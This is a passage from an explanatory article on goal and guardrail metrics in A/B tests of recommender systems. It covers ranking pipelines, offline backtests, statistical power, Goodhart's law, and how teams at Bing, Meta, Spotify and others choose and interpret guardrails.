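# Guardrail metrics in A/B tests of machine-learned recommender systems

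## How recommenders are tested on live users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as songs in a playlist, posts in a feed, products in a shop, or colleagues who could check a piece of work. Most large recommenders learn from how people responded to earlier recommendations, and the companies that run them change them constantly. Before releasing a new version to everyone, a company usually runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a random share of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. The team responsible for the change names its goal metrics in advance, which the new version should improve, such as listening time or sales. It also names guardrail metrics, which the change is not meant to improve but must not harm; loading time is a common example.

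### From candidates to a ranked list

A service with millions of items cannot examine each one closely for every user, so it chooses recommendations in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the three usual stages. Candidate generation picks a small set from what may be billions of items, ranking scores that set with more elaborate models, and re-ranking adjusts the order for goals such as variety and revenue.

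The social network X has published much of its recommender's code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used the 2025 release to trace one post through these stages, a reply written by someone the viewer does not follow. When the viewer opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and others from models of the viewer's interests. It drops duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. It then adds information about the author and the viewer to each remaining post. A machine-learned model uses this information to calculate 15 probabilities, such as the probability that the viewer will like, reply to or repost the post. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

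With the default settings in the code, the system then multiplies the post's score by 0.75 because the author is outside the viewer's network, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves the post with 0.5625 of its original score. Further filters, if X has switched them on, remove spam and violent or adult material. The remaining posts appear in the timeline with advertisements and account suggestions between them.

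Engineers can check the predicted probabilities against what people later do, but they can't check the weights this way. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weights express the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 version, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. If a post has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, it scores 0.205 on those three reactions alone. A second post with a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.1% of a reply scores about 0.184. In August 2026, X published new weights that reduced the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the same probabilities now give the first post 0.12 and the second 0.175, which reverses their order.

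Other platforms work similarly. Meta's page *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a system that gathers public posts, collects signals about them and ranks them by their predicted value to the user. The system predicts reactions such as commenting, opening the author's profile, turning on a video's sound and scrolling to the next post.

The user then responds or does nothing, and the service logs any taps, pauses and purchases. Engineers use those logs to train the next version of the recommender and to judge whether it is any better.

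### Backtests and Top-N accuracy

An easy way to judge a new recommender is to backtest it on choices people have already made. Engineers give the recommender only the data from before a choice, then check whether its list contains what the person chose. No user sees the list. Researchers usually call this offline evaluation. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of the practice, describes it as the dominant method in academic work, where few people have access to a live platform. Companies also use it to first screen new recommenders before a live trial.

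A common backtest score is Top-N accuracy, the share of cases in which at least one of the first N recommendations matches what the person chose or did. Here is an invented example with five evenings on a film service.

| Evening | First three recommendations | Film the person watched | Match in first 1? | Match in first 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | D, B, E | E | No | Yes |
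| 3 | F, A, G | H | No | No |
| 4 | B, C, A | C | No | Yes |
| 5 | G, D, F | G | Yes | Yes |

Top-1 accuracy is two out of five, or 40%. Top-3 accuracy is four out of five, or 80%.

A backtest's weakness is that it treats people's past choices as the correct answers, even though they could choose only from what they saw or thought of. On the third evening, the person watched film H, so the recommender scores a miss. But the old recommender may have put H at the top of the screen and never displayed F. The person might have preferred F, and the log doesn't show whether they would have.

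Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, explain that standard practice in offline evaluation counts an item with no recorded response as irrelevant, so a good recommendation that the user never came across earns no credit. Since the recorded responses cluster on popular items, the scoring also tends to favour recommenders that push those items. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the gaps depend on what the old system displayed and what users chose to click, so engineers cannot treat the recorded responses as a fair sample of the missing ones.

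In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested how much gaps in the data matter when engineers want to know which of two recommenders is better. They used two datasets in which researchers had filled in many of the gaps. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, 51 users had also judged a pool of films that several algorithms recommended. For KuaiRec, which comes from the video app Kuaishou, 1,411 users had seen nearly all of 3,327 videos. Parajuli and colleagues ranked about a hundred recommender configurations on the ordinary, incomplete data and then again on the fuller data.

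On MovieLens the two rankings agreed weakly. For the target the researchers thought most practical, putting films of strong interest into a list of ten, the best correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 65 of every 100 pairs of recommenders, compared with 50 by chance. On KuaiRec the correlation was negative in every design the researchers tried, from −0.17 down to −0.59, so the recommender that looked better in the ordinary test was more often the worse one. The MovieLens result is less extreme but harder to dismiss, because KuaiRec is probably a hard case. Its data could not be split by date, and some of the models had to treat the share of a video watched as if it were a rating.

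Even with complete data, a backtest cannot measure how people would react to a new list. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, which covers a recommender at Meta that suggests reviewers for code changes. Backtests of such tools assume that whoever reviewed a change was the right person for it. That person may not have been the best choice, and the programmer might have picked someone else from a different list. In one experiment, the backtest predicted that Top-1 accuracy would fall by about 21 percentage points, but it fell by about 5 points with live users.

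### The A/B test

In an A/B test, a company runs two versions of its recommender at once, randomly assigning some users to the existing version (the control) and others to the changed one (the treatment). In *A/B Testing*, Quin, Weyns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 141 studies of the method and found that algorithms are among the main things companies test with it. They divide the work into design, execution and evaluation. In the design phase, the team sets its hypothesis, metrics and test length.

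The random draw keeps differences between people from distorting the comparison. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give an example from Microsoft's Office 365 in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. Subscribers who see more error messages are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and are also more attached to the product. A company that compared people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them would likewise confuse the effect of the recommendations with differences between the users. A random draw gives both groups roughly the same mix of heavy and light users, and of people who differ in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the screen looks the same in both groups, users also cannot tell which one they are in.

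The unit of assignment is what gets randomly assigned to a version, such as a user, a session or an item. Kohavi and colleagues recommend assigning users in most cases and keeping each person on the same version across visits. In one of three experiments at Meta, Rigby and colleagues randomized by code change, so the same programmer could see both recommenders. In the other two, they randomized by programmer. Assigning sessions or items provides many more units from the same number of people, which usually makes the estimate more precise, but people then move back and forth between versions. If a recommender slowly bores its users, they will also be bored when they use the control, and the comparison will miss the effect.

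A hypothetical music service puts 100,000 users in each group for two weeks. Control users listen for 40.0 minutes a day on average and treatment users for 40.8, so the estimated effect is a gain of 0.8 minutes. Some of that gain may be due to chance. The averages would differ a little even if both groups had the same recommender, because random assignment would put a few more heavy listeners in one group. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random error in the estimate, is 0.3 minutes in this example.

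A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from 0.2 to 1.4 minutes. If the service repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. *t-Testing the Waters* (2025), a paper on the assumptions behind A/B tests, defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as this one if the change made no difference. Here it is about 0.008. People often misread it as the probability that the new recommender is useless. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or equivalently when the 95% interval excludes zero. Rigby and colleagues used a stricter 99% interval because they were testing several hypotheses at once.

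Power is the probability that a test reaches its intended finding when the true effect is a given size. Suppose the true gain in the music example were only 0.3 minutes. With a standard error of 0.3, the team would find a significant increase in about 17% of such tests. Four times as many users would halve the standard error and raise the power to about 52%. Effects this small are normal at large companies. Kohavi and colleagues put typical improvements to key metrics at between 0.1% and 2%, and 0.3 minutes out of 40 is 0.75%.

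Low statistical power is more dangerous when a team is looking for harm than when it is looking for a gain, because "no significant change" may only mean that the test was too small to detect the harm. Statisticians therefore use inferiority tests to find evidence of harm and non-inferiority tests to show that any harm is smaller than a tolerance set in advance.

### Goal metrics, guardrail metrics and the overall evaluation criterion

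Rigby and colleagues compare goal and guardrail metrics to the measurements in a drug trial. A trial of an anti-inflammatory drug measures whether the drug reduces inflammation. Doctors also record side effects, especially deaths, and may stop the trial if these are worse than in the comparison group, however well the drug reduces inflammation. Similarly, the goal metric measures a new recommender's intended effect, and guardrail metrics measure its side effects. At Meta, one guardrail was the time reviewers spent looking at each code change, because the team worried that new recommendations might lead people to approve changes with barely a glance.

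Whether a metric is a guardrail depends on its role in the test. The time a code change spends in review was a guardrail in two of the Meta experiments and the goal in the other, where the team was trying to shorten it.

*GateSID* (2026) reports a test that used both success and guardrail metrics for a recommender designed to handle new items as well as established ones. For a month, the company sent 20% of its traffic to the new recommender and another 20% to the control, randomly assigning users to each. The total value of goods sold rose by 2.6%, orders by 1.6% and the rate at which people clicked on items by 1.1%. The guardrails were page loading time, advertising revenue and the diversity of the recommendations, of which only diversity concerns the recommendations themselves. The paper describes all three as stable.

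Companies that run many tests often want a single standard for judging them, usually called the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). It can be one metric or a weighted combination of several. Kohavi and colleagues say it should be measurable during a test and plausibly drive what the company wants in the long run. They rule out profit, since a company can increase short-term profit by raising prices and do worse later. Revenue alone is also unsuitable, because a search engine such as Microsoft's Bing could raise it for a while by covering the page with advertisements. Bing's OEC therefore weighs revenue against measures of the user's experience, such as how many times each person comes back. When Bing tried longer advertisement headlines in 2012, revenue rose by 12% with no significant damage to the key user-experience measures.

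An OEC measures a whole recommender by its results across everyone in the test, although it resembles the weighted sum that X uses to rank posts for a single viewer.

Goal metrics normally go into the OEC. A guardrail can go in too, with a very heavy weight, or stay outside as a separate limit. Kohavi and colleagues treat these two approaches as equivalent. They give the example of a cruise ship whose owners experiment with the food and lighting. Passenger safety should weigh so much that no improvement in the food could make up for a loss of safety. The approaches are equivalent only if the weight is that heavy. Suppose the music service's OEC adds one point for each 1% gain in listening and subtracts three for each 1% rise in app crashes. A change that increases listening by 4% and crashes by 1% scores one point and passes. If crashes are instead a guardrail with no tolerance for an increase,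 the same change fails.

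## Why a goal metric can rise while quality falls

A bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant compared with the search results. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for the company's share of all searches and for revenue per search. The short-term increases were a poor guide to those goals, because relying on them would have favored worse search results.

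Bing's ranker is a search ranker, not a recommender in the usual sense, but the same reasoning applies to recommenders because they also order items and companies also judge them by what people do next. Someone who gets a poor list of films may scroll further, open more descriptions and start several films before settling on one. A goal metric that counts films started can therefore rise when the list gets worse. Recommenders may even be harder to judge, because a repeated query is a fairly clear sign of trouble, while a person who scrolls for another ten minutes may be having fun or may still be looking for something.

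Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) note that most recommenders rank items by predicted engagement, which is often a crude proxy for an item's value to the user. A company that also uses engagement as its goal metric is using the same proxy to rank the items and to evaluate the ranking.

YouTube had this problem before 2012, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. The search and recommendations team put video views above everything else, and the article sums up the result as "Frustrated users, but lots of clicks". When YouTube changed how it measured success, views fell by about 20% in one day. The fall suggests that many views had depended on ranking videos to get views, though it doesn't prove that the new recommendations were better.

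### More queries from fewer visits

Kohavi and colleagues break down the number of distinct queries in a month like this:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. If someone repeats a query within 30 minutes, with no other query in between, the repeat isn't counted.

In an A/B test, the company decides how many users go into each group, so the number of users can't show whether the change is good. Sessions per user should go up, assuming satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session are harder to interpret, because a rise may mean that people need more attempts to finish a task, while a fall may mean that they find the answer sooner or give up. Kohavi and colleagues want this number to fall only if people still complete their tasks.

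Here is an invented month in which the treatment makes search results worse.

| | Control | Treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| Sessions per user | 10.0 | 9.8 | −2.0% |
| Distinct queries per session | 2.500 | 2.805 | +12.2% |
| Total distinct queries | 2,500,000 | 2,748,900 | +10.0% |

The two changes multiply to about 1.10 (0.98 × 1.122), so a team that looked only at total queries would launch the treatment. The separate rows show people coming back less often and searching more each time, which is hard to reconcile with better results.

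The paper gives no sessions-per-user result for the test with the Bing bug, so the real split may have been different. For experiments in general, it recommends that Bing treat sessions per user as the key metric to increase and not judge results by distinct queries alone.

### Goodhart's law and a model of selection

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

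As a general rule this is too strong, because some measures remain useful when people aim for them. A small model helps to separate the cases. Call a change's measured gain on the goal metric g, and split it into two parts:

g = q + e

A goal metric can rise while quality falls if other causes raise the metric by more than the drop in quality lowers it. For example, when a bug made Bing's search results worse, frustrated users searched more, and the extra searches raised the metric overall.

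Suppose that q and e are jointly normal with mean zero across all the changes a team might test. Each then follows a bell curve centred on no effect, as does any weighted sum of the two. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calls normal effects with mean zero a "workhorse model" in research on A/B tests. A mean of zero is a reasonable start because, according to Kohavi and colleagues, only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were meant to improve.

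Under these assumptions, the expected effect on quality of a change with measured gain g is:

E[q|g] = g × cov(q,g) / var(g)

The variance, var(g), measures how spread out the measured gains are. The covariance, cov(q,g), is positive if changes with larger measured gains tend to have better effects on quality, and negative if they tend to have worse ones. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of a straight line that predicts a change's effect on quality from its measured gain.

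Suppose q has a standard deviation of 1, e has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is −0.7. The calculation goes as follows:

- cov(q,e) = −0.7 × 1 × 2 = −1.4
- cov(q,g) = var(q) + cov(q,e) = 1 − 1.4 = −0.4
- var(g) = var(q) + var(e) + 2cov(q,e) = 1 + 4 − 2.8 = 2.2
- slope = −0.4 / 2.2 ≈ −0.18

Larger measured gains predict lower quality. A measured gain of 3 predicts a quality effect of about −0.55. The prediction is loose, but about 71% of changes with that gain reduce quality, compared with half of all changes. If the team launched every change with a positive measured gain, the average launch would reduce quality by 0.22. If it launched only the top 1% by measured gain, the average reduction would be 0.72, because stricter selection on measured gain tends to favor changes that harm quality more.

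Adding users to a test doesn't solve this problem. Random error in the estimated gain weakens the link between g and q, so reducing that error brings the slope closer to its full value of −0.18. Chou found a related problem in simulations of changes that had no effect on the main metric. Launching on a proxy alone produced more false positives than the 5% the test was supposed to allow, and the rate rose with the number of users unless the proxy matched the main metric perfectly.

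The slope is negative only if cov(q,e) < −var(q). With the standard deviations above, this requires a correlation below −0.5. If e varied less than q, no correlation could make the slope negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a similar result for normal effects in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They show that stricter selection on the measure keeps improving the true goal if the goal varies more than the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. The example does not meet this condition, because q has variance 1 and e has variance 4.

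The −0.7 is invented, and a real team would have to judge whether a similar value is plausible for its own metric. It is most plausible when users who are struggling can raise the metric, for example by entering more queries, scrolling more or starting more films.

### When the goal metric is a good guide

If q and e are independent, the slope in the example becomes 0.2. Larger measured gains then predict better quality, but on average only a fifth of the gain comes from quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the effects are independent and normal. Among the options that score highest on the measure, the correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks towards zero extremely slowly.

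Independence gives less protection when e can take extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large effects on the goal, the correlation between the metric and the goal becomes negative among the top scorers. An enormous gain is then more likely to come from a large discrepancy than from a large improvement in quality. The Bing bug fits this pattern, since its 30% rise in revenue was far larger than a typical improvement. But some large gains are real, as with Bing's longer advertisement headlines, so a team can't dismiss them all.

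The argument also fails when the goal metric closely tracks quality, so that e is small or moves in the same direction as q. Chou found close tracking between two Netflix metrics in 15 A/B tests with 50 treatment groups. The tests came from a programme that used plays as its main metric and clicks as the proxy. Treatments that increased clicks also tended to increase plays, and the relationship was strong and roughly linear. About 60% of the treatments had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays.

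Chou estimated that Netflix would gain more plays by judging tests by clicks alone than by plays alone, because effects on plays were so hard to measure. This held across the range of test sizes in the data, from about 1 million to 25 million per group. A weighted mix of the two did best overall, with 52% of the weight on clicks at the typical size of about 5 million per group and about 90% on plays in the largest tests.

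Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, report similar agreement at ShareChat, a short-video company. They checked three common proxies: daily active users, a count of users and days with some positive engagement, and time spent. In the company's past experiments, none of the three disagreed with the main metric about which version was better.

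These results are good reasons not to assume that every proxy is misleading, but they compare one business metric with another. Plays are closer than clicks to what Netflix wants, but a person can still play a film and regret it. Past experiments also cover only the kinds of change a company has already tried. A bug or a new type of recommender may raise clicks in a way that none of the earlier changes did.

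### What a guardrail adds

A guardrail gives the team a second measurement, ideally one with different errors. Suppose the team in the example also measures s = q + u, where u has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of both q and e. The best prediction of quality is now about −0.09g + 0.48s. If the team launches only changes that raise g without lowering s, the average launch improves quality by 0.40, whereas launching on g alone reduced it by 0.22. The team also launches fewer changes, since about 22% pass both checks and 50% pass the first.

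An unchanged guardrail doesn't rule out a fall in quality. For a change with a measured gain of 3 on the goal metric and no movement in the guardrail s, the predicted effect on quality is still −0.28, because the guardrail has its own error and the gain on the goal metric is still evidence of lower quality.

A guardrail is also less useful if it can rise for the same bad reason as the goal metric. During the Bing bug, poor search results raised both queries and revenue per user, so revenue would have been useless as a guardrail for queries. Sessions per user is a better candidate because frustration should eventually make people visit less. But it is also a proxy, and it can move in the wrong direction at first.

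In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) describe a separate experiment in which a large commercial search engine deliberately showed some users worse results. It ran for 47 days in early 2011 and involved 2.2 million users. The treatment group got an older ranker with a simpler model. Nearly every query returned a different set or order of results in the top ten, although many kept the same first three or five.

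On the first day, unique queries per session were over 2% higher in the treatment group. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, then began to fall. The fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A team using sessions per user as its guardrail would have had no significant evidence of harm after a week, and some harms take far longer to appear.

Song and colleagues then looked at about 10,000 users, split between the two groups, who first made one of the badly affected searches after the third week. In the treatment group, sessions per user fell by 5% over the first few days and by 20% at the worst point. These users also moved to easier searches, such as looking for a website they already knew. Their click rate fell at first but later recovered to about the control group's level, partly because they had stopped using the search engine for harder questions.

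Extending a test gives slow effects time to appear, but it may not make the estimate more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the confidence interval for the percentage change in sessions per user barely narrows as a test goes on. More users join over time, which should narrow the interval, but the differences between light and heavy users grow faster than the average number of sessions. For a more precise estimate, the team also needs more users per day.

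A metric that responds faster may be a worse measure of what the company wants to know. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that, in past experiments, the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it detected movements in the long-term metric.

Companies can also ask users directly. At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Retentive Relevance*) asked users right after a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected almost 64,000 answers in 18 countries. The answers were better than clicks, likes and other engagement signals at predicting whether users returned the next day.

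Users may want to come back for more videos like one they watched without thinking it was worth their time. For motivational, learning and do-it-yourself videos, users' average answers about wanting to come back had a correlation of 0.69 with their answers about whether a video was worth their time. For subjects such as celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was only 0.51, so the two answers could often differ.

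## Choosing goal and guardrail metrics before the test

A guardrail catches a loss only if someone thought to measure it. A team choosing its metrics therefore starts with the change itself and the people it could hurt:

1. State what the change should do, and for whom.
2. List who could lose from it, and how.
3. Find a measure for each possible loss.
4. For each measure, fix the direction that counts as harm, the population, the time window and the tolerated loss.
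5. Name the person who decides what happens if the loss goes beyond the tolerance.
6. Write all this down before anyone sees results.

### From a hypothesis to a list of losses

Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends a simple hypothesis that the chosen metrics could disprove. "The new recommender will strengthen our brand" doesn't qualify if no metric in the test measures the brand. A better hypothesis is "People who open the Up Next list will finish more of the videos in it", which the metrics could disprove and which also specifies which users to measure.

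Users are the most obvious people a change could harm, but an average can hide their losses. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, describes three patterns that recur at the audio streaming company Spotify. People may use the improved part of the product more and another part less, and end up less satisfied. The average user may gain while one group loses. Finally, people may try something because it is new, then return to their old habits within weeks.

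Airbnb built its guardrail system because a team could improve its own metrics while harming another team's, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). A recommender can also take attention or income away from the people who make or sell the items it recommends.

In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg gives the example of a team that wants a new version of its "Recommended For You" section to increase engagement. The section might just draw people away from "Best Sellers". To detect this loss, the team uses engagement with "Best Sellers" as a guardrail metric, with engagement with "Recommended For You" as the goal metric.

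Suppose control users click on ten items a month in each section, while treatment users click on twelve in "Recommended For You" and eight in "Best Sellers". The goal metric is up 20%, and the guardrail has caught that clicks only moved from one section to the other. But the guardrail would also fall if treatment users clicked on fourteen and nine, even though their total would be up 15%. If the team only cares about the total, total clicks would be the better guardrail. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that develop and test changes to an industrial recommender, similarly uses composite guardrail metrics that weigh gains against losses, so one falling indicator can't block a change by itself. However, a total hides losses in individual sections, which matter if some sellers depend on "Best Sellers".

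### Direction, population, time window and tolerated loss

The harmful direction is easy to specify for crashes or loading time, where more is worse. It is harder to specify for time on site, because it depends on the change being tested.

The population should include the people the change can affect and, for the goal metric, few others. When Microsoft first tested a weather forecast in Bing's search results, it found no significant effects. Most people in the test never searched for the weather, so Microsoft needed to compare only those who did. To identify them in the control group, it had to log whether Bing would have displayed the forecast for each search. Liu and Chamberlain (2018), in *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies*, describe the same dilution at the online fashion shop ASOS. If a change affects 5% of users and raises a metric by 2% among them,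 the effect across all users is only 0.1%. Measuring just the affected users makes the effect 20 times larger, but the standard error only about 4.5 times larger if those users vary as much as everyone else. Guardrails sometimes need the wider population, because a new feature can slow the page for people who never use it.

Teams also need to define user groups by something the change can't alter, such as country or account age. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bing test where this wasn't done. Sessions per user rose significantly both among people who saw a certain kind of extra link and among people who didn't, but not across all users combined. The new ranking showed the links to fewer people. Those who stopped seeing them were less active than the group they left and more active than the group they joined, so their move raised both averages.

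The time window has to be long enough for the loss to appear. When Microsoft's Edge browser prompted people to add a favourite site, clicks on favourites rose 2.07% over the four-week test, but the effect was limited to the visit in which people saw the prompt. A recommender can also start badly and improve as it gathers data about its users. Harm can take more than a week to show up in sessions per user, as it did in the search experiment with deliberately worse results.

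The tolerated loss, or margin, is the hardest number to choose. Schultzberg thinks that choosing it improves decisions more than the statistical test does, because the team has to say how much of one metric it would give up for another. A margin can be absolute or relative, and the difference can be large. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* describes a 1% margin on an app's crash rate as a rise of one percentage point. If 0.5% of sessions crash, that rise would triple the rate to 1.5%, whereas a relative rise of 1% would take it to only 0.505%.

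Someone also has to decide what to do after a breach, and it should not be the person whose project is at stake. At Airbnb, a breach goes to the affected teams and other stakeholders. In *AgentX*, breaches also go to human reviewers, although agents run much of the rest of the process. Reviewers may have options besides launching or stopping. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that finds the smallest set of changes to a recommender's settings that brings its secondary objectives back above their guardrail thresholds.

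### Why the record comes first

Rydberg warns that if teams wait for the results before deciding what counts as harm, they will explain every harm away. *When A/B tests tell you what you want to hear* (2026), also by Rydberg, lists typical excuses: users resist change, the metric misses the real value of the feature, the sample wasn't representative.

These excuses are persuasive because they are sometimes true. If a team tests ten independent metrics at the 5% level and the change affects none of them, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, as Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* also calculates. A team that sees harm on one guardrail out of ten can therefore reasonably say that it may be due to chance, but teams seldom apply the same doubt to improvements.

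Dmitriev and colleagues also think people question surprising losses more than surprising gains. On the MSN home page, Microsoft replaced a button that opened Outlook's website with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. Measures of satisfaction and retention didn't change significantly, and clicks on the mail button fell rapidly from day to day. The team concluded that people were probably clicking because they were confused, and stopped the test early.

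A written plan also limits false wins. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) lists several choices that can lead analysts to launch useless features too often. Analysts can check the results every day and stop as soon as they look favourable, choose metrics or user groups after seeing the results, or switch between statistical decision rules.

Researchers disagree about how common p-hacking is in A/B tests. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) used 2,101 commercial experiments to study whether people stop tests because of the p-value. MSI's summary of that work, published under the same title, reports that 57% of experimenters engaged in some form of p-hacking. But *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no evidence of it in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms, or in a larger sample of over 16,000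 p-values covering all the outcome metrics.

Even if the more reassuring result is right, it doesn't address Rydberg's worry, because both studies looked for people who manufacture significant results. If a team gets an accurate p-value for a harmed guardrail and launches anyway, the p-values won't show it. Rydberg's own evidence is experience at a company that sells an experimentation platform, so nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often teams explain harm away.

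A plan written before the test will miss some harms, because nobody can list them all in advance. Under a sensible plan, the team investigates if an unplanned metric looks bad, and perhaps repeats the test. A good result on an unplanned metric can suggest an idea for the next test, but it isn't a reason to launch. The plan can also allow exceptions, provided the person who makes one records the reason and what the company will measure later to check that decision.

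### Directionality and sensitivity

A usable metric must be directional and sensitive. It is directional if a rise reliably indicates an improvement or reliably indicates a deterioration. It is sensitive if the experiment can detect a change of realistic size.

Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, explain how Bing checked both, using a collection of more than 100 past experiments. The experiment's owner and a panel of experts labelled each one as good or bad for users. They drew on user studies and feedback as well as metrics, since labels based only on the existing metrics would have favoured those metrics. Bing then scored any proposed metric by its agreement with the labels:

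agreement = max(N₊, N₋) / N

N is the number of experiments, N₊ is the number in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label, and N₋ is the number in which it moved significantly the other way. The formula uses the larger of N₊ and N₋ because lower is better for some metrics, such as loading time.

This score mixes the two tests. Suppose one metric is right in 30 experiments out of 100, wrong in 25 and flat in the rest, while another is right in 10 and never wrong. The first scores 0.30 and the second 0.10, even though the first is wrong nearly half the time when it moves. Dmitriev and Wu mostly ignored wrong movements because these usually had known causes and other metrics gave a warning. Ignoring them is riskier for a guardrail, which may be the only metric that could detect a particular loss. A team choosing guardrails would do better to look at N₊ / (N₊ + N₋) as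 well, which is 55% for the first metric and 100% for the second.

Dmitriev and Wu thought the direction of sessions per user was excellent in principle, but the metric rarely moved and had the lowest agreement of the common search metrics they compared. If people need a roughly constant number of web searches, Bing can gain sessions only by taking them from another search engine, and few people switch during a short test. Outside search, Jeunen and colleagues note that many experiments also fail to move a company's main long-term metric, partly because it is insensitive.

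Time on site tends to have the opposite problem. It can rise because people enjoy the recommendations or because they can't find anything to watch. It can also fall for good reasons. Schultzberg describes an express checkout at an online grocer that is meant to increase purchases but also reduces the time customers spend on the site. But time spent never contradicted the main metric in ShareChat's past experiments, so it can be a fair guide for a product that people use for entertainment. A team can often improve such a metric by separating its good and bad parts, for example by counting minutes of watching separately from minutes of browsing. Bing tried a similar change, replacing the time until a user's first click with the time until the first click that kept the user away for at least 30 seconds. Sensitivity almost doubled and agreement with the labels tripled.

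In Spotify's *Lesson 7*, a metric's sensitivity depends on how noisy it is and whether the change can move it at all. Analysts can reduce noise by adjusting for what each user did before the test. In Spotify's illustration, this removes 80% of the variance in total streams, because heavy listeners tend to remain heavy listeners, but only 20% of the variance in whether someone creates a playlist. Cutting variance by 80% improves precision as much as having five times as many users. But no adjustment helps if most users never encounter the change.

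A guardrail metric can miss real harm if the test has too little power to detect it. In an MSN experiment, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that the confidence interval extended about 5% in either direction and that the test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more, so it could have missed a drop of several percent.

### Microsoft's four metric types

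Most teams at Microsoft calculated hundreds of metrics for each experiment but used only a handful to decide whether to launch. Dmitriev and colleagues sort the metrics into four types by role.

**Data quality metrics** show whether the experiment ran correctly. The most useful one compares the number of users in each group with the planned split. Suppose a company plans an even split and finds 100,000 users in the control group and 98,000 in the treatment group. Chance would produce a gap at least this large only about seven times in a million, so something has probably removed users from one group, and the missing users may differ from the rest.

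MSN found such a gap when it lengthened a picture slideshow from 12 slides to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, and the treatment group had fewer users than planned. Some people had liked the longer slideshow so much that the bot filter misclassified them as bots and deleted them from the data. After the team corrected the filter, the group sizes matched the plan and the data showed that engagement had increased substantially.

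**Overall evaluation metrics** make up the OEC, the standard for judging whether the change succeeded.

Guardrail metrics can get slightly worse without blocking a launch, since almost any new feature slows a page a little. Dmitriev and colleagues generally don't allow these metrics to get much worse.

**Local and diagnostic metrics** cover one feature or one step of a process, and help to explain why the OEC moved. They are poor grounds for launching a change because a feature can easily take clicks from its neighbours. They can also make a beneficial change look harmful. When MSN moved a block of links higher up its home page, the block's click rate fell by 40% because views of the block rose by 200% while clicks on it rose by only 74%. Clicks on the page as a whole didn't change significantly, and revenue increased.

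A metric's type depends on its role in a test, so it can change between tests, as review time did at Meta. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a different approach at Spotify, which also treats every success and guardrail metric as a "deterioration metric". Even if a team hopes to increase music listening, Spotify checks whether it has fallen.

### Guardrails for recommenders

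The best guardrails depend on the change, but these seven cover most of the losses that a recommender can cause.

| Guardrail | Loss it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Latency (loading time) | People wait longer because the new model is slower | The average shifts if the mix of page loads changes |
| Hides and complaints | People see items they dislike or find offensive | Few people complain, and some leave instead; a more visible "hide" button raises the count |
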